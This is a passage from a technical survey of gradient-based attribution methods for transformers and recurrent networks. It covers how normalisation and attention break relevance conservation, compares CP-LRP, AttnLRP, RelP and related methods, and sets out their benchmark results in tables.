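In a decoder with only one layer, earlier tokens can affect the next-token prediction only through this route, so they would all score exactly zero, even if the model only copied the first word of the text. The problem is less extreme in deeper models because their later layers receive the embedding mixed with the outputs of earlier layers. The embedding's length relative to those outputs therefore matters, just as the length of BERT's word vector relative to its position vector does.

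A baseline other than the zero vector brings the lost route back. Along it, the score relative to another token's embedding b is

(e − b) · g_attention = −b · g_attention

which is usually not zero. HotFlip's estimate for swapping one word for another survives normalisation for the same reason.

The scores also sum to exactly zero at the top of the model. A decoder normalises the residual stream once more before computing its logits, and it predicts the next token from the last position only. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that the vector at that position, just before the final normalisation, is perpendicular to the logit's gradient with respect to it. That vector is the sum of the last token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers at that position. If we score each of these terms by its dot product with the gradient, the positive and negative scores cancel, whatever the logit's value.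 Without the final normalisation, the logit would be a linear function of the vector, and the scores would add up to the logit exactly.

Kanavalau and colleagues studied how the final normalisation affects training. It prevents a model from reducing its error just by making this vector longer. When they removed the normalisation without replacing it, the logits grew rapidly.

### Why attention doesn't conserve the total either

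For each position j, an attention layer computes a matching score q_ij with every token i. Softmax turns these scores into weights p_ij that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average

y_j = Σ_i p_ij x_i

A token's vector x_i enters this formula twice, as content to be averaged and as part of what determines the weights. The position that receives the average supplies a vector x′_j of its own, the query, which also affects the weights. Gradient × input follows all these routes and adds them up. Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues gives the result:

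Σ_i R(x_i) + Σ_j R(x′_j) = Σ_j R(y_j) + 2 Σ_j Cov_j(q, x) · ∂f/∂y_j

The covariance measures whether tokens with higher matching scores also have systematically different content. It will rarely be zero, because the matching scores are computed from the content. It appears twice because a matching score is a product of a token and a query, and gradient × input counts products twice, as it does with an LSTM's gates. (The proposition assumes centred inputs, but the more general equation in the paper's appendix reduces to the same covariances without that assumption.)

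Suppose two tokens have the one-number vectors 1 and 0, the query is 1, and the matching scores are 1.1 and 0. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75. Gradient × input gives the first token 0.956, of which 0.206 comes from its effect on the weights. It gives the query another 0.206 and the second token 0. The scores add up to 1.16, over 50% more than the output they are meant to explain. A layer can inflate or reduce the total, depending on the sign of the last term in the equation.

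Attention can also make the gradient understate a token's influence. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes two positions that contain the same information and each have an attention weight of 0.5. Lowering the matching score of one moves its weight to the other and leaves the output the same, so the gradient with respect to either score is zero, even though lowering both together would change the output. This is the same problem as in the "dreadful" and "awful" example, but inside the network. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

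### Treating norms and weights as constants

Ali and colleagues repair both kinds of layer by changing only the backward pass. They detach the attention weights and the norms that LayerNorm divides by, meaning they keep the values but treat them as constants when computing gradients. They then compute ordinary gradient × input. Other researchers call this method CP-LRP because it amounts to applying LRP's basic rule to layers that have become linear.

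In the example with e = (3, 4), f is now e₁ / 5. The gradient is (0.2, 0), so the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to f. If (3, 3) is the word part and (0, 1) the position part, the word gets 0.6 and the position gets 0. In the attention example, the first token gets 0.75 and everything else gets 0, so the scores again add up to the output.

These rules leave out real effects. In the example, the position vector does lower f, which would be 0.71 without it instead of 0.6. Plain gradient × input scored the vector −0.096, close to that difference, while the repaired version gives zero. Edin and colleagues explain that when one component of the stream disappears in a real layer, the vector gets shorter and normalisation amplifies all the other components, which partly makes up for the loss. An ordinary gradient includes this compensation and so understates the component's contribution, while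 a gradient with constant norms leaves it out. The right choice depends on whether one wants to know what a component supplied or what would happen without it.

The rule for attention gives the query no relevance, although the query helped select which tokens' information was passed on. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that LRP already used this rule for LSTM gates. AttnLRP was designed partly to restore the relevance that this rule omits.

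Xu and colleagues show that if only the norm is treated as a constant, the raw gradients still average zero because the mean is still subtracted, so averaging them remains useless.

### What the repair changes in tests

To check conservation, Ali and colleagues plotted the sum of the input scores against the model's output for a sentiment classifier and a model that recognises handwritten digits. With the repair, the sums followed the outputs closely, though small gaps remained, probably because the biases in linear layers absorb some of the relevance. The sums from plain gradient × input did not follow the outputs, and for the digits they almost moved in the opposite direction.

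Their test of faithfulness on text has two versions. The first starts from a sentence containing only "unknown" tokens and restores the real tokens in order of their scores, highest first. A good method raises the probability of the correct class quickly, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. The second replaces tokens with "unknown", starting with those whose summed scores are smallest in absolute value, and measures how far the logits move, so a smaller number is better. The table gives the results for short film reviews (SST-2) and long ones (IMDB).

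| | Restoring, short | Restoring, long | Replacing, short | Replacing, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Constant norms | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

Holding both the attention weights and the norms constant gave the best result on all seven text datasets, in both versions of the test. Most of the gain came from the norms. Holding only the attention weights constant sometimes made the results slightly worse, as with the long reviews in the first version. Plain gradient × input was still far better than a random order, so its scores still carried some information in these models.

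Results on newer models are similar but less uniform. Edin and colleagues built a method that combines constant norms with two other changes to the gradient, then took out the changes one at a time. They measured how much the output dropped when they removed the highest-scoring tokens. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, letting the norms vary again reduced this drop from 0.69 to 0.36 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.59 to 0.37 on Gemma 2 2B. The exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, where the drop was larger without constant norms on five of six datasets. On a second measure, the change in output when only the top tokens remain, that model did better with constant norms on most of the datasets.

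Arras and colleagues used a grammatical task in which a model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They counted how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject.

| | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Constant norms and attention weights | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
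| Size of the gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

On GPT-2 small, gradient × input did no better than random scores. For BERT and GPT-2, the size of the same gradient identified the subject far more often, so the gradient contained the information and the signed sum lost it. This doesn't explain the Llama results, where the size of the gradient did worse than the signed sum. The test also depends on models using the subject to pick the right verb form, which is likely but not certain for every sentence.

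Normalisation can explain only part of why gradients mislead in transformers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested a version of GPT-2 small retrained to work without LayerNorm. It used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a vector in the residual stream with the vector from a different text, then compared the estimates with the actual effects. The estimates were no more accurate than for the ordinary model. This doesn't conflict with the zeros derived above, which concern shrinking a vector rather than replacing it. But it suggests that other nonlinear parts of the network make gradients unreliable for changes that large, and holding the norms constant doesn't address those parts.

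## What do newer relevance rules for transformers repair?

CP-LRP, which holds the norms and attention weights constant, makes the token scores add up to the right total again, but it ignores how the model computed those weights. AttnLRP follows relevance through that computation too. Later researchers have extended its rules to position information and applied similar rules to the vectors inside a model. Others have questioned whether following relevance through the softmax improves the scores.

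### AttnLRP, operation by operation

An attention layer multiplies a query by a token's key, the vector that the token supplies for matching, to get a matching score. Later it multiplies the resulting weight by the token's content. Gradient × input counts such products twice. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally, so with N factors

R(factor) = R(product) / N

*AttnLRP* derives this equal split from the Shapley method, which averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors can be switched on. If all the factors start at zero, the product stays at zero until the last one is switched on. Each factor comes last in equally many orders, so each gets the same share.

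For softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation at the actual input. With q_i for the matching scores and p_i for the weights,

R(q_i) = q_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_j R(p_j))

In the earlier attention example, the matching scores were 1.1 and 0, the weights were 0.75 and 0.25, and the output was 0.75, all from the first token's content. The equal split gives 0.375 each to that token's content and its weight. The softmax rule then passes on 1.1 × (0.375 − 0.75 × 0.375) = 0.10 of the weight's 0.375, and the query and the token's key get 0.05 each. The first token gets a total of 0.43, the query gets 0.05, and the other 0.27 stays in the softmax.

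AttnLRP counts this remainder as the relevance of a hidden bias. Softmax gives equal, nonzero weights when every matching score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its input. No relevance is missing once the bias is included, but the scores a reader sees add up to 0.48, compared with 0.75 for CP-LRP.

Some earlier versions of LRP for attention made the softmax pass on all the relevance it received. This strict conservation can produce enormous values that cancel in the next layer down. A matching score can be zero even though its attention weight is not. If a rule assigns such a score a relevance of 0.1, the ε-rule must divide the 0.1 among terms that add up to zero. With terms of +1 and −1 and an ε of 0.000001, the shares are 100,000 and −100,000.

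Normalisation layers pass each dimension's relevance through unchanged, which amounts to holding the norm constant, as Ali and colleagues do. Activation functions also pass on all their relevance because each has only one input. Linear layers use the ε-rule.

### The same rules as a modified gradient

A program doesn't have to carry relevance through the network at all. It can carry a coefficient m backward, as it would an ordinary gradient, and multiply only at the end:

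R_i = x_i · m_i

where x_i is the value of an input or neuron. Putting this form into each rule shows what the rule does to the gradient, apart from ε.

| Operation | Ordinary gradient multiplies by | AttnLRP multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | the weight | the weight |
| Product of two factors | the other factor | half the other factor |
| Activation function | its slope | its output divided by its input |
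| Normalisation | a slope that includes the change in the norm | a slope with the norm held constant |
| Softmax | its slope | its slope |

The softmax rule is ordinary gradient × input. The activation rule makes a larger difference. SiLU, the activation function in Llama, has its lowest point at an input of about −1.28, where its output is −0.28 and its slope is zero. No gradient passes back through SiLU at that point, but the activation rule uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.22, so relevance still passes through.

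*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this modified gradient on forecasting models and computes it in a single backward pass. It ranks inputs by the mean absolute value of their relevance over many examples. LXT, AttnLRP's software library, contains a fast implementation and a slower one that makes the rules explicit. Its documentation says LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use.

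To save memory, a program can store only some of the intermediate results and recompute the rest. The method then takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers.

### How AttnLRP did in tests

The tests in *AttnLRP* used Llama 2 7B to classify film reviews (IMDB) and to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. The researchers replaced tokens with a baseline value, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger area means a better attribution.

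They also had two models answer questions about a passage and checked how often the highest-scoring token lay within the correct answer. This test assumes that a model relies only on the answer, which they acknowledge is not entirely true.

| | Reviews, Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia, Llama 2 7B | Questions, Mixtral 8x7B | Questions, Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
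| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Gradient × input was barely better than chance on Llama 2, and AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column. The method that scored closest to it on Wikipedia and in the question tests multiplies attention weights by their gradients, then combines the results across successive layers. That method keeps only positive values, so it can't show evidence against an output.

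These results are weaker evidence about the softmax rule than they seem. AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP was small on Flan-T5-XL, which has standard attention layers, and very large on Mixtral, whose feed-forward part has several expert networks with gates and a further softmax. Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method used LRP only inside attention and had no rule for the activation functions in feed-forward networks. Comparing against such a version also tests the feed-forward rules.

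On an image transformer, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule in its linear layers and 6.06 with the γ-rule, while AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19. Nearly all the difference between the lowest and highest scores came from changing the rule in the linear layers. The researchers didn't use the γ-rule on language models, where they saw no comparable noise in the attribution scores.

### Relevance that belongs to a position

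AttnLRP also leaves a question open at the input. BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding, and the relevance of the sum has to go somewhere. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, apply the ε-rule to this addition. With w_d for dimension d of the word vector and p_d for the same dimension of the position vector, the position gets

R(p_d) = p_d / (w_d + p_d + ε) · R(w_d + p_d)

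In the earlier normalisation example, the word part (3, 3) and the position part (0, 1) add up to (3, 4), which has norm 5. If the output is the second dimension divided by this norm, treated as a constant, it equals 4 / 5 = 0.8. The word gets 0.6 of this and the position gets 0.2. A method that reports only the word's share therefore loses a quarter of the output, even if every later layer conserves relevance.

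Llama, Qwen and Gemma rotate each query and key in every layer instead of adding a position vector. The rotation angles depend on the token's position, so that matching scores reflect how far apart two tokens are. A rotation is linear, and AttnLRP passes all the relevance through it to the unrotated query or key. No relevance is lost in this case, but the position gets none of it.

Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as a factor in a product and give it half of the relevance. They treat the input as a set of token-position pairs and record the position's relevance separately for each layer. This changes where relevance ends up, because in deeper layers the vector at one position already contains content from other tokens. AttnLRP passes relevance back to those tokens, while the positional half in Bakish and colleagues' method stays with the position where the rotation took place.

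In tests that restore or remove tokens in order of their scores, the new method did better than AttnLRP, mostly by small margins. The area under the restoring curve rose from 0.779 to 0.796 on film reviews with Llama 2 7B. With Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction. On the questions, the positional relevance alone reached 0.374, more than AttnLRP's score for the words, so a token's position evidently affects these models' predictions.

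The method also adds up scores differently, which complicates the comparison. A token's final score is the sum of the positive parts of its word relevance and of its positional relevance in each layer. This is meant to stop negative contributions in the last layers from cancelling positional relevance found elsewhere.

When Bakish and colleagues removed the separate positive-only sums for each layer, the restoring score for film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. The reduced method was also worse than AttnLRP on two of the three other measures. So the positional rule improved the scores only when combined with a sum that prevents cancellation.

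### The same rules inside the model

LRP gives every neuron a relevance score as it works backward to the input, and *AttnLRP* uses these scores to find neurons worth changing. The language model Phi-1.5 continued "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responds to texts about cold. When the researchers switched it off and amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. The example shows that the scores can identify neurons that influence the output, but it doesn't show how much the cold neuron mattered, because both neurons were changed at once.

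Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, tested relevance rules on internal vectors more systematically. Their benchmark was activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt, replaces the vector at one point in the network with the vector from a second prompt, and records how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every replacement. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by the formula that HotFlip uses for words:

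(n_new − n_old) · g

where n is the internal vector and g its gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula and replaces g with the LRP coefficient m. It holds the norms constant, uses the same activation rule as AttnLRP, and splits relevance equally at gates. However, it treats the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does.

In each test prompt, two people went somewhere and one then gave the other an object, and the model had to name the recipient. The prompts came in pairs, with the two names swapped in the second. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching over 100 pairs was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also clearly improved the correlation in the residual stream across eight models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the gains were smaller for the outputs of the attention layers. These correlations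 measure how well the pattern of effects matches, but they don't test whether the sizes of the effects are right.

RelP sums each vector's dimensions with their signs, and the resulting cancellation is correct here because patching replaces the whole vector. The second prompt also provides a natural reference, so RelP doesn't need to use a zero vector. The near-perfect correlation therefore supports using signed sums to estimate the effect of a specific replacement, but it doesn't show that multiplying a token's embedding by m accounts for the token equally well.

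In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the parts of Pythia-70M that match a verb to its subject. The circuits they found with RelP reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with integrated gradients, but RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten steps along an integration path.

The R-lens, a 2026 tool, makes the same replacement for another purpose. Its predecessor, the Jacobian lens, averages the gradients of the later layers over many texts and uses the result to translate an internal vector into a ranked list of words. The R-lens computes this average while holding the norms constant and applying the rules for activation functions and gates. In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens brings up "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2, while the Jacobian lens doesn't do so until layer 14.

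The R-lens had an advantage on all but the smallest models tested. In nearly every model, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate answer also reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than removing the Jacobian lens's direction did. Some of the gain in readability may still come from concepts that the later layers would have revealed anyway.

AttnLRP, RelP and the R-lens handle norms, activation functions and gates the same way but differ on attention. AttnLRP propagates relevance through the softmax, RelP skips the softmax, and the R-lens keeps attention's ordinary gradient.

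### The same product with different brackets

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equal split can assign different scores to the inputs of the same function, depending on how the multiplication is grouped. Let y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If a program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the rule gives 12 to the bracket and 12 to the third input, then splits the bracket's 12 into 6 for each of the first two inputs. If the program computes 2 × (3 × 4), the first input gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

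| | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal split, one product of three | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both programs compute the same function, so the equal split violates implementation invariance. Leave-one-out satisfies it, because setting any of the three numbers to zero removes the whole 24, regardless of the order in which the program multiplies them. Gradient × input also gives each number a score of 24.

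In a standard attention layer, the softmax sits between the two matrix multiplications, so they can't be regrouped. Linear attention has no softmax, so they can be grouped either way. You et al. trained small linear-attention networks on images of handwritten digits and ran both groupings with the same weights. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave identical scores for the two versions, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

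Invariance didn't make a method accurate, however. The correlation of integrated gradients with leave-one-out was −0.37, further from agreement than AttnLRP's 0.07 and −0.07.

Standard transformers may also have this problem. When positions are encoded as rotations, a matching score is the product of a query, two rotations and a key. A program can apply the rotations separately or combine them into one rotation for the distance between the tokens. Both give the same score, but splitting relevance equally at each multiplication can assign different shares to the query, the key and the positions.

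### Closer to leave-one-out, or better at deletion?

To find out whether the softmax rule helps, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on two BERT classifiers, one for short film reviews (SST) and one for long ones (IMDB). They measured how well each method's scores correlated with leave-one-out scores, computed by masking tokens. They also ran a deletion test, in which they removed tokens once from lowest score to highest and once from highest to lowest, then took the difference between the two results. A higher difference is better.

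| | Correlation, short | Deletion, short | Correlation, long | Deletion, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

On the short reviews, skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation with leave-one-out, although AttnLRP was slightly ahead in the deletion test. On the long reviews, the correlations were nearly equal and CP-LRP was ahead in the deletion test. The paper's introduction says that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on insertion and deletion measures, but its own results show this only for the short reviews. The stronger evidence for AttnLRP on such tests is its lead on Llama 2.

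A method can agree better with leave-one-out and still do worse in a deletion test, because leave-one-out removes each token separately, while a deletion test removes tokens cumulatively. In the review with both "dreadful" and "awful", both words have small leave-one-out scores. In a deletion test, once "dreadful" is gone, the prediction can depend on "awful". A method that gives both words high scores will therefore disagree with leave-one-out but do well in the deletion test.

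The last row of the table makes the difference plain. Leave-one-out agrees with itself perfectly, yet on the long reviews it scored less than half as much in the deletion test as either LRP method. The measures also use the scores differently, since correlation depends on their sizes and deletion only on their order. (For the long reviews, deletion removed blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out still masked single ones.)

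You et al. also tried skipping the softmax in only some of BERT's twelve layers. On the short reviews, skipping it in the last six raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly higher than when they skipped it in every layer. They conclude that the softmax rule causes most of its errors in the middle and later layers. But on the long reviews, skipping it in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

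The deletion scores for the short reviews were also sensitive to small changes. Skipping the softmax in every layer except the first gave 0.98, and skipping it in the first layer too reduced the score to 0.79. That drop is much larger than AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP, so the lead is weak evidence that AttnLRP is better.

AttnLRP can make errors at the softmax because it relies on the softmax's slope. If several matching scores are large and similar, the weights are nearly even, and a small change to one score may have little effect even though removing its token could matter a lot. CP-LRP avoids this error by not measuring the effect on the weights. Neither method is likely to be right for every layer. The experiments cover only BERT and small linear-attention networks. The researchers suggest a single rule for a whole attention block but haven't developed one.

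### Why the right total is not enough

Splitting the 24 into three equal shares conserves relevance perfectly, but so would 24, 0 and 0, because conservation fixes only the total. Plotting the summed scores against the model's output can therefore expose a faulty rule, but even a close match can't confirm that the right tokens got the relevance. Leave-one-out doesn't conserve the total in this example, yet each of its three scores correctly gives the effect of setting that input to zero.

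Conservation says even less about what happens inside one token. Take the token (2, −1) with the gradient (1, 2) from the earlier example, and put a normalisation layer in front of the linear model:

f = (e₁ + 2e₂) / |e|

The norm is √5. With the norm held constant, the two dimension scores are +0.89 and −0.89. They add up to 0, which is the model's output, so conservation holds exactly. If a second token contributes 1.5 to the logit, the token scores are 0 and 1.5, and their total again equals the output. Dimension scores of +1,000 and −1,000 for the first token would also satisfy conservation.

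With the norm held constant, the normalisation layer no longer forces the signed sum to zero for every word. The sum is zero here only because this embedding happens to be perpendicular to the modified gradient. A heatmap still shows the token as blank, even though replacing it with the token (1, 0) would raise its part of the logit from 0 to 1.

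## Do experiments show that signed sums miss important tokens?

A heatmap can leave a token blank even though replacing that token would change the output, and only experiments can show how often this misleads people who use trained networks. In the main comparisons, published from 2016 to 2021, the results depended on the type of network. Signed sums found important words well on convolutional and recurrent networks, usually better than the size of the gradient did. They did badly on BERT, but probably not because conflicting evidence within each word cancelled out.

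### What the separate dimensions add

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, tested whether a word's dimension scores contain information that their sum loses. They used convolutional networks trained on newsgroup posts and scored the words with LRP. For each post, they added up the words' embeddings into one summary vector, weighting the words by their relevance. They did this in two ways:

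one weight per word: d_i = Σ_t R_t x_it

one weight per dimension: d_i = Σ_t R_it x_it

Here x_it is dimension i of the embedding of word t, R_it is the relevance of that dimension, and R_t is the word's signed sum. The second version should help with words that have several meanings, because it can keep only the relevant part of the embedding.

The researchers then split the test posts in half and guessed each post's topic from the most similar summary vectors in the other half. The table gives the accuracy for their best network. Sensitivity is the squared gradient.

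| | LRP | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per word | 78.5% | 77.7% |
| One weight per dimension | 80.8% | 79.9% |

Summing the scores lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for both LRP and sensitivity. Sensitivity scores are squares, so they are never negative and can't cancel. A more likely cause than cancellation is that reducing the scores to a single weight discards the information about which dimensions mattered. In two other networks, accuracy fell somewhat more with LRP than with sensitivity (2.5 points against 1.5, and 2.4 against 1.9), so cancellation may have contributed there. The accuracies varied by about half a point between random splits.

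The test also doesn't measure faithfulness. Arras and colleagues computed relevance for the topic that the network had predicted, and the network was right 80.2% of the time. The summary vectors may therefore mostly reflect its prediction. The dimension scores evidently contain more information than their sum, but that doesn't mean the sum misses important words.

### Documents stitched together from sentences

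Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, built documents in which a program could check where the evidence was. They shuffled the sentences of newsgroup posts and joined them ten at a time, then did the same with Yelp reviews. If a network assigns such a document to the motorcycle group, its evidence probably comes from a sentence about motorcycles. An attribution method got a point when its highest-scoring word was in a sentence from the predicted class. Unlike a deletion test, this test leaves every sentence intact, although the document as a whole makes no sense.

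They tested five networks, none of them a transformer. The table shows the share of points for three of them: an LSTM, a GRU (a simpler gated recurrent network) and a convolutional network (CNN).

| | Posts, GRU | Posts, LSTM | Posts, CNN | Reviews, GRU | Reviews, LSTM | Reviews, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Size of the gradient (L2) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
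| Gradient × input | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Gradient × input beat the size of the gradient on all five networks and both datasets. On the reviews, the size of the gradient was hardly better than picking a word at random, and sometimes worse. Poerner and colleagues think this is because it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. In a stitched review that the network classifies as positive, a word like "dreadful" may well have the largest gradient, even though it comes from a negative review.

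In a second test, networks read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural. A method got a point if its highest-scoring word was the verb's subject. When the LSTM predicted correctly, the size of the gradient found the subject 63% of the time, gradient × input 73% and LRP 86%. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have been right 66% of the time.

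These results make it unlikely that cancellation often hides the decisive word in such networks. However, only the highest-scoring word counted, so a method could miss several other important words and still earn the point. The comparison also changes two things at once, because gradient × input keeps the signs and multiplies by the embedding. The tests measure whether a method finds evidence for the predicted class, which puts any unsigned score at a disadvantage.

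### The same products, combined in two ways

Atanasova and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the sum. They combined the same products of gradient and embedding in two ways. One was an average, which ranks tokens exactly as the signed sum does. The other was an L2 norm, which squares the products first so that they can't cancel.

The researchers trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on three datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each label. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The other two datasets were film reviews averaging 835 tokens and tweets averaging about 20, both labelled by sentiment. Each result is an average over five copies of a model, trained from different random starts.

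Their composite score combines five measures. The first is how well a method's ranking matches the words that people marked, and the second is how accurately the scores predict the model's confidence. For the third, they masked tokens from the highest score down, in steps of 10%, and recorded the model's performance. The last two check consistency. If two copies of a model have similar internal activations for a text, they should get similar scores for it, and the same should hold for two texts that produce similar activations in one model. The researchers rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. For BERT, the composite scores were:

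| | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Saliency, average | 0.772 | 0.671 | 0.707 |
| Saliency, L2 | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 |

For gradient × input, replacing the average with the L2 norm roughly doubled the score on two datasets, and on the film reviews the average did worse than random scores. The L2 norm also scored higher than the average on the other two networks, though the gap was small for the CNN on tweets (0.636 against 0.613). For saliency, the two methods scored about the same.

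The smoothing effect that Atanasova and colleagues suspected should have hurt saliency too, since saliency averages just as many numbers. Saliency would be unaffected only if its numbers had no signs. Captum's saliency function returns absolute gradients by default, though it isn't certain that the researchers used that function with its default setting.

They also tested guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative values at every ReLU. BERT uses a different activation function, so this rule doesn't apply and the method should give the ordinary gradient. The table shows two of the five measures separately, for BERT on e-SNLI.

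| | Match with marked words | Masking (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.297 | 56.05 |
| Saliency, L2 | 0.615 | 38.01 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.615 | 38.01 |
| Saliency, average | 0.614 | 37.98 |
| Guided backpropagation, average | 0.340 | 53.43 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.624 | 37.05 |
| Gradient × input, average | 0.356 | 56.98 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.24 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 56.05 |

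Saliency and guided backpropagation give the same results with the L2 norm, as they should if their gradients are the same, but widely different results with the average. Averaging the same numbers can produce such different rankings only if one of the averages ignores the signs, so the saliency average was almost certainly an average of absolute values. Averaging 768 positive numbers did no harm, so the other two averages did worse because they added numbers of opposite sign.

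The masking results are weak evidence that cancellation made gradient × input miss important tokens. Occlusion is leave-one-out with a zero vector in place of the token, and Shapley sampling averages a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens. Both produce signed scores without summing over dimensions, so nothing can cancel inside a token. Yet on this test they did about as badly as the average of gradient × input, and no better or only slightly better than a random order. The pattern was similar on the CNN and the LSTM. Occlusion's poor result is odd, because it measures the effect of removing a token and the test removes tokens. The test favoured unsigned scores, for reasons that are unclear, so a poor result on it doesn't point to cancellation.

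The match with marked words is more informative. On e-SNLI with BERT, occlusion scored 0.537, while the average of gradient × input scored only 0.356, not far above random, so the signed sum lost information that occlusion, another signed score, kept. The gap was much smaller on the CNN, at 0.487 against 0.435. For film reviews on the CNN, the average matched the marked words slightly better than the L2 norm did, at 0.121 against 0.113. Chance cancellation should also affect a CNN with hundreds of embedding dimensions, so the much larger loss on BERT suggests a cause specific to that model. However, these scores measure agreement with the words that people marked, and the model may have relied on other words.

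The average and the L2 norm also differ in that a token with a large negative total ranks at the bottom by average but at the top by L2 norm. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of the signed sum would have separated this effect from cancellation, but the study didn't test this.

### Planted tokens

The planted-token test described in the first section has a known answer, so it doesn't depend on masking or human judgement. Besides the single token and the ordered pair, Bastings and colleagues used a rule called token in context, where a class token determines the label only if another special token is also present. For the rules with two tokens, they inserted lone special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label. Otherwise, a model could have learned to treat any text with a special token differently.

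They compared the size of the gradient, the average of its signed components, and gradient × input. The table shows precision, the share of planted tokens that a method put at the top of its ranking. Each range covers three datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews and online comments labelled as toxic or not.

| | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
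| BERT, average gradient | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LSTM, size of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, average gradient | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

On the LSTM, gradient × input found every single planted token. It beat the size of the gradient in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and rule and tied it in one. For ordered pairs, the size of the gradient usually found only one of the two tokens.

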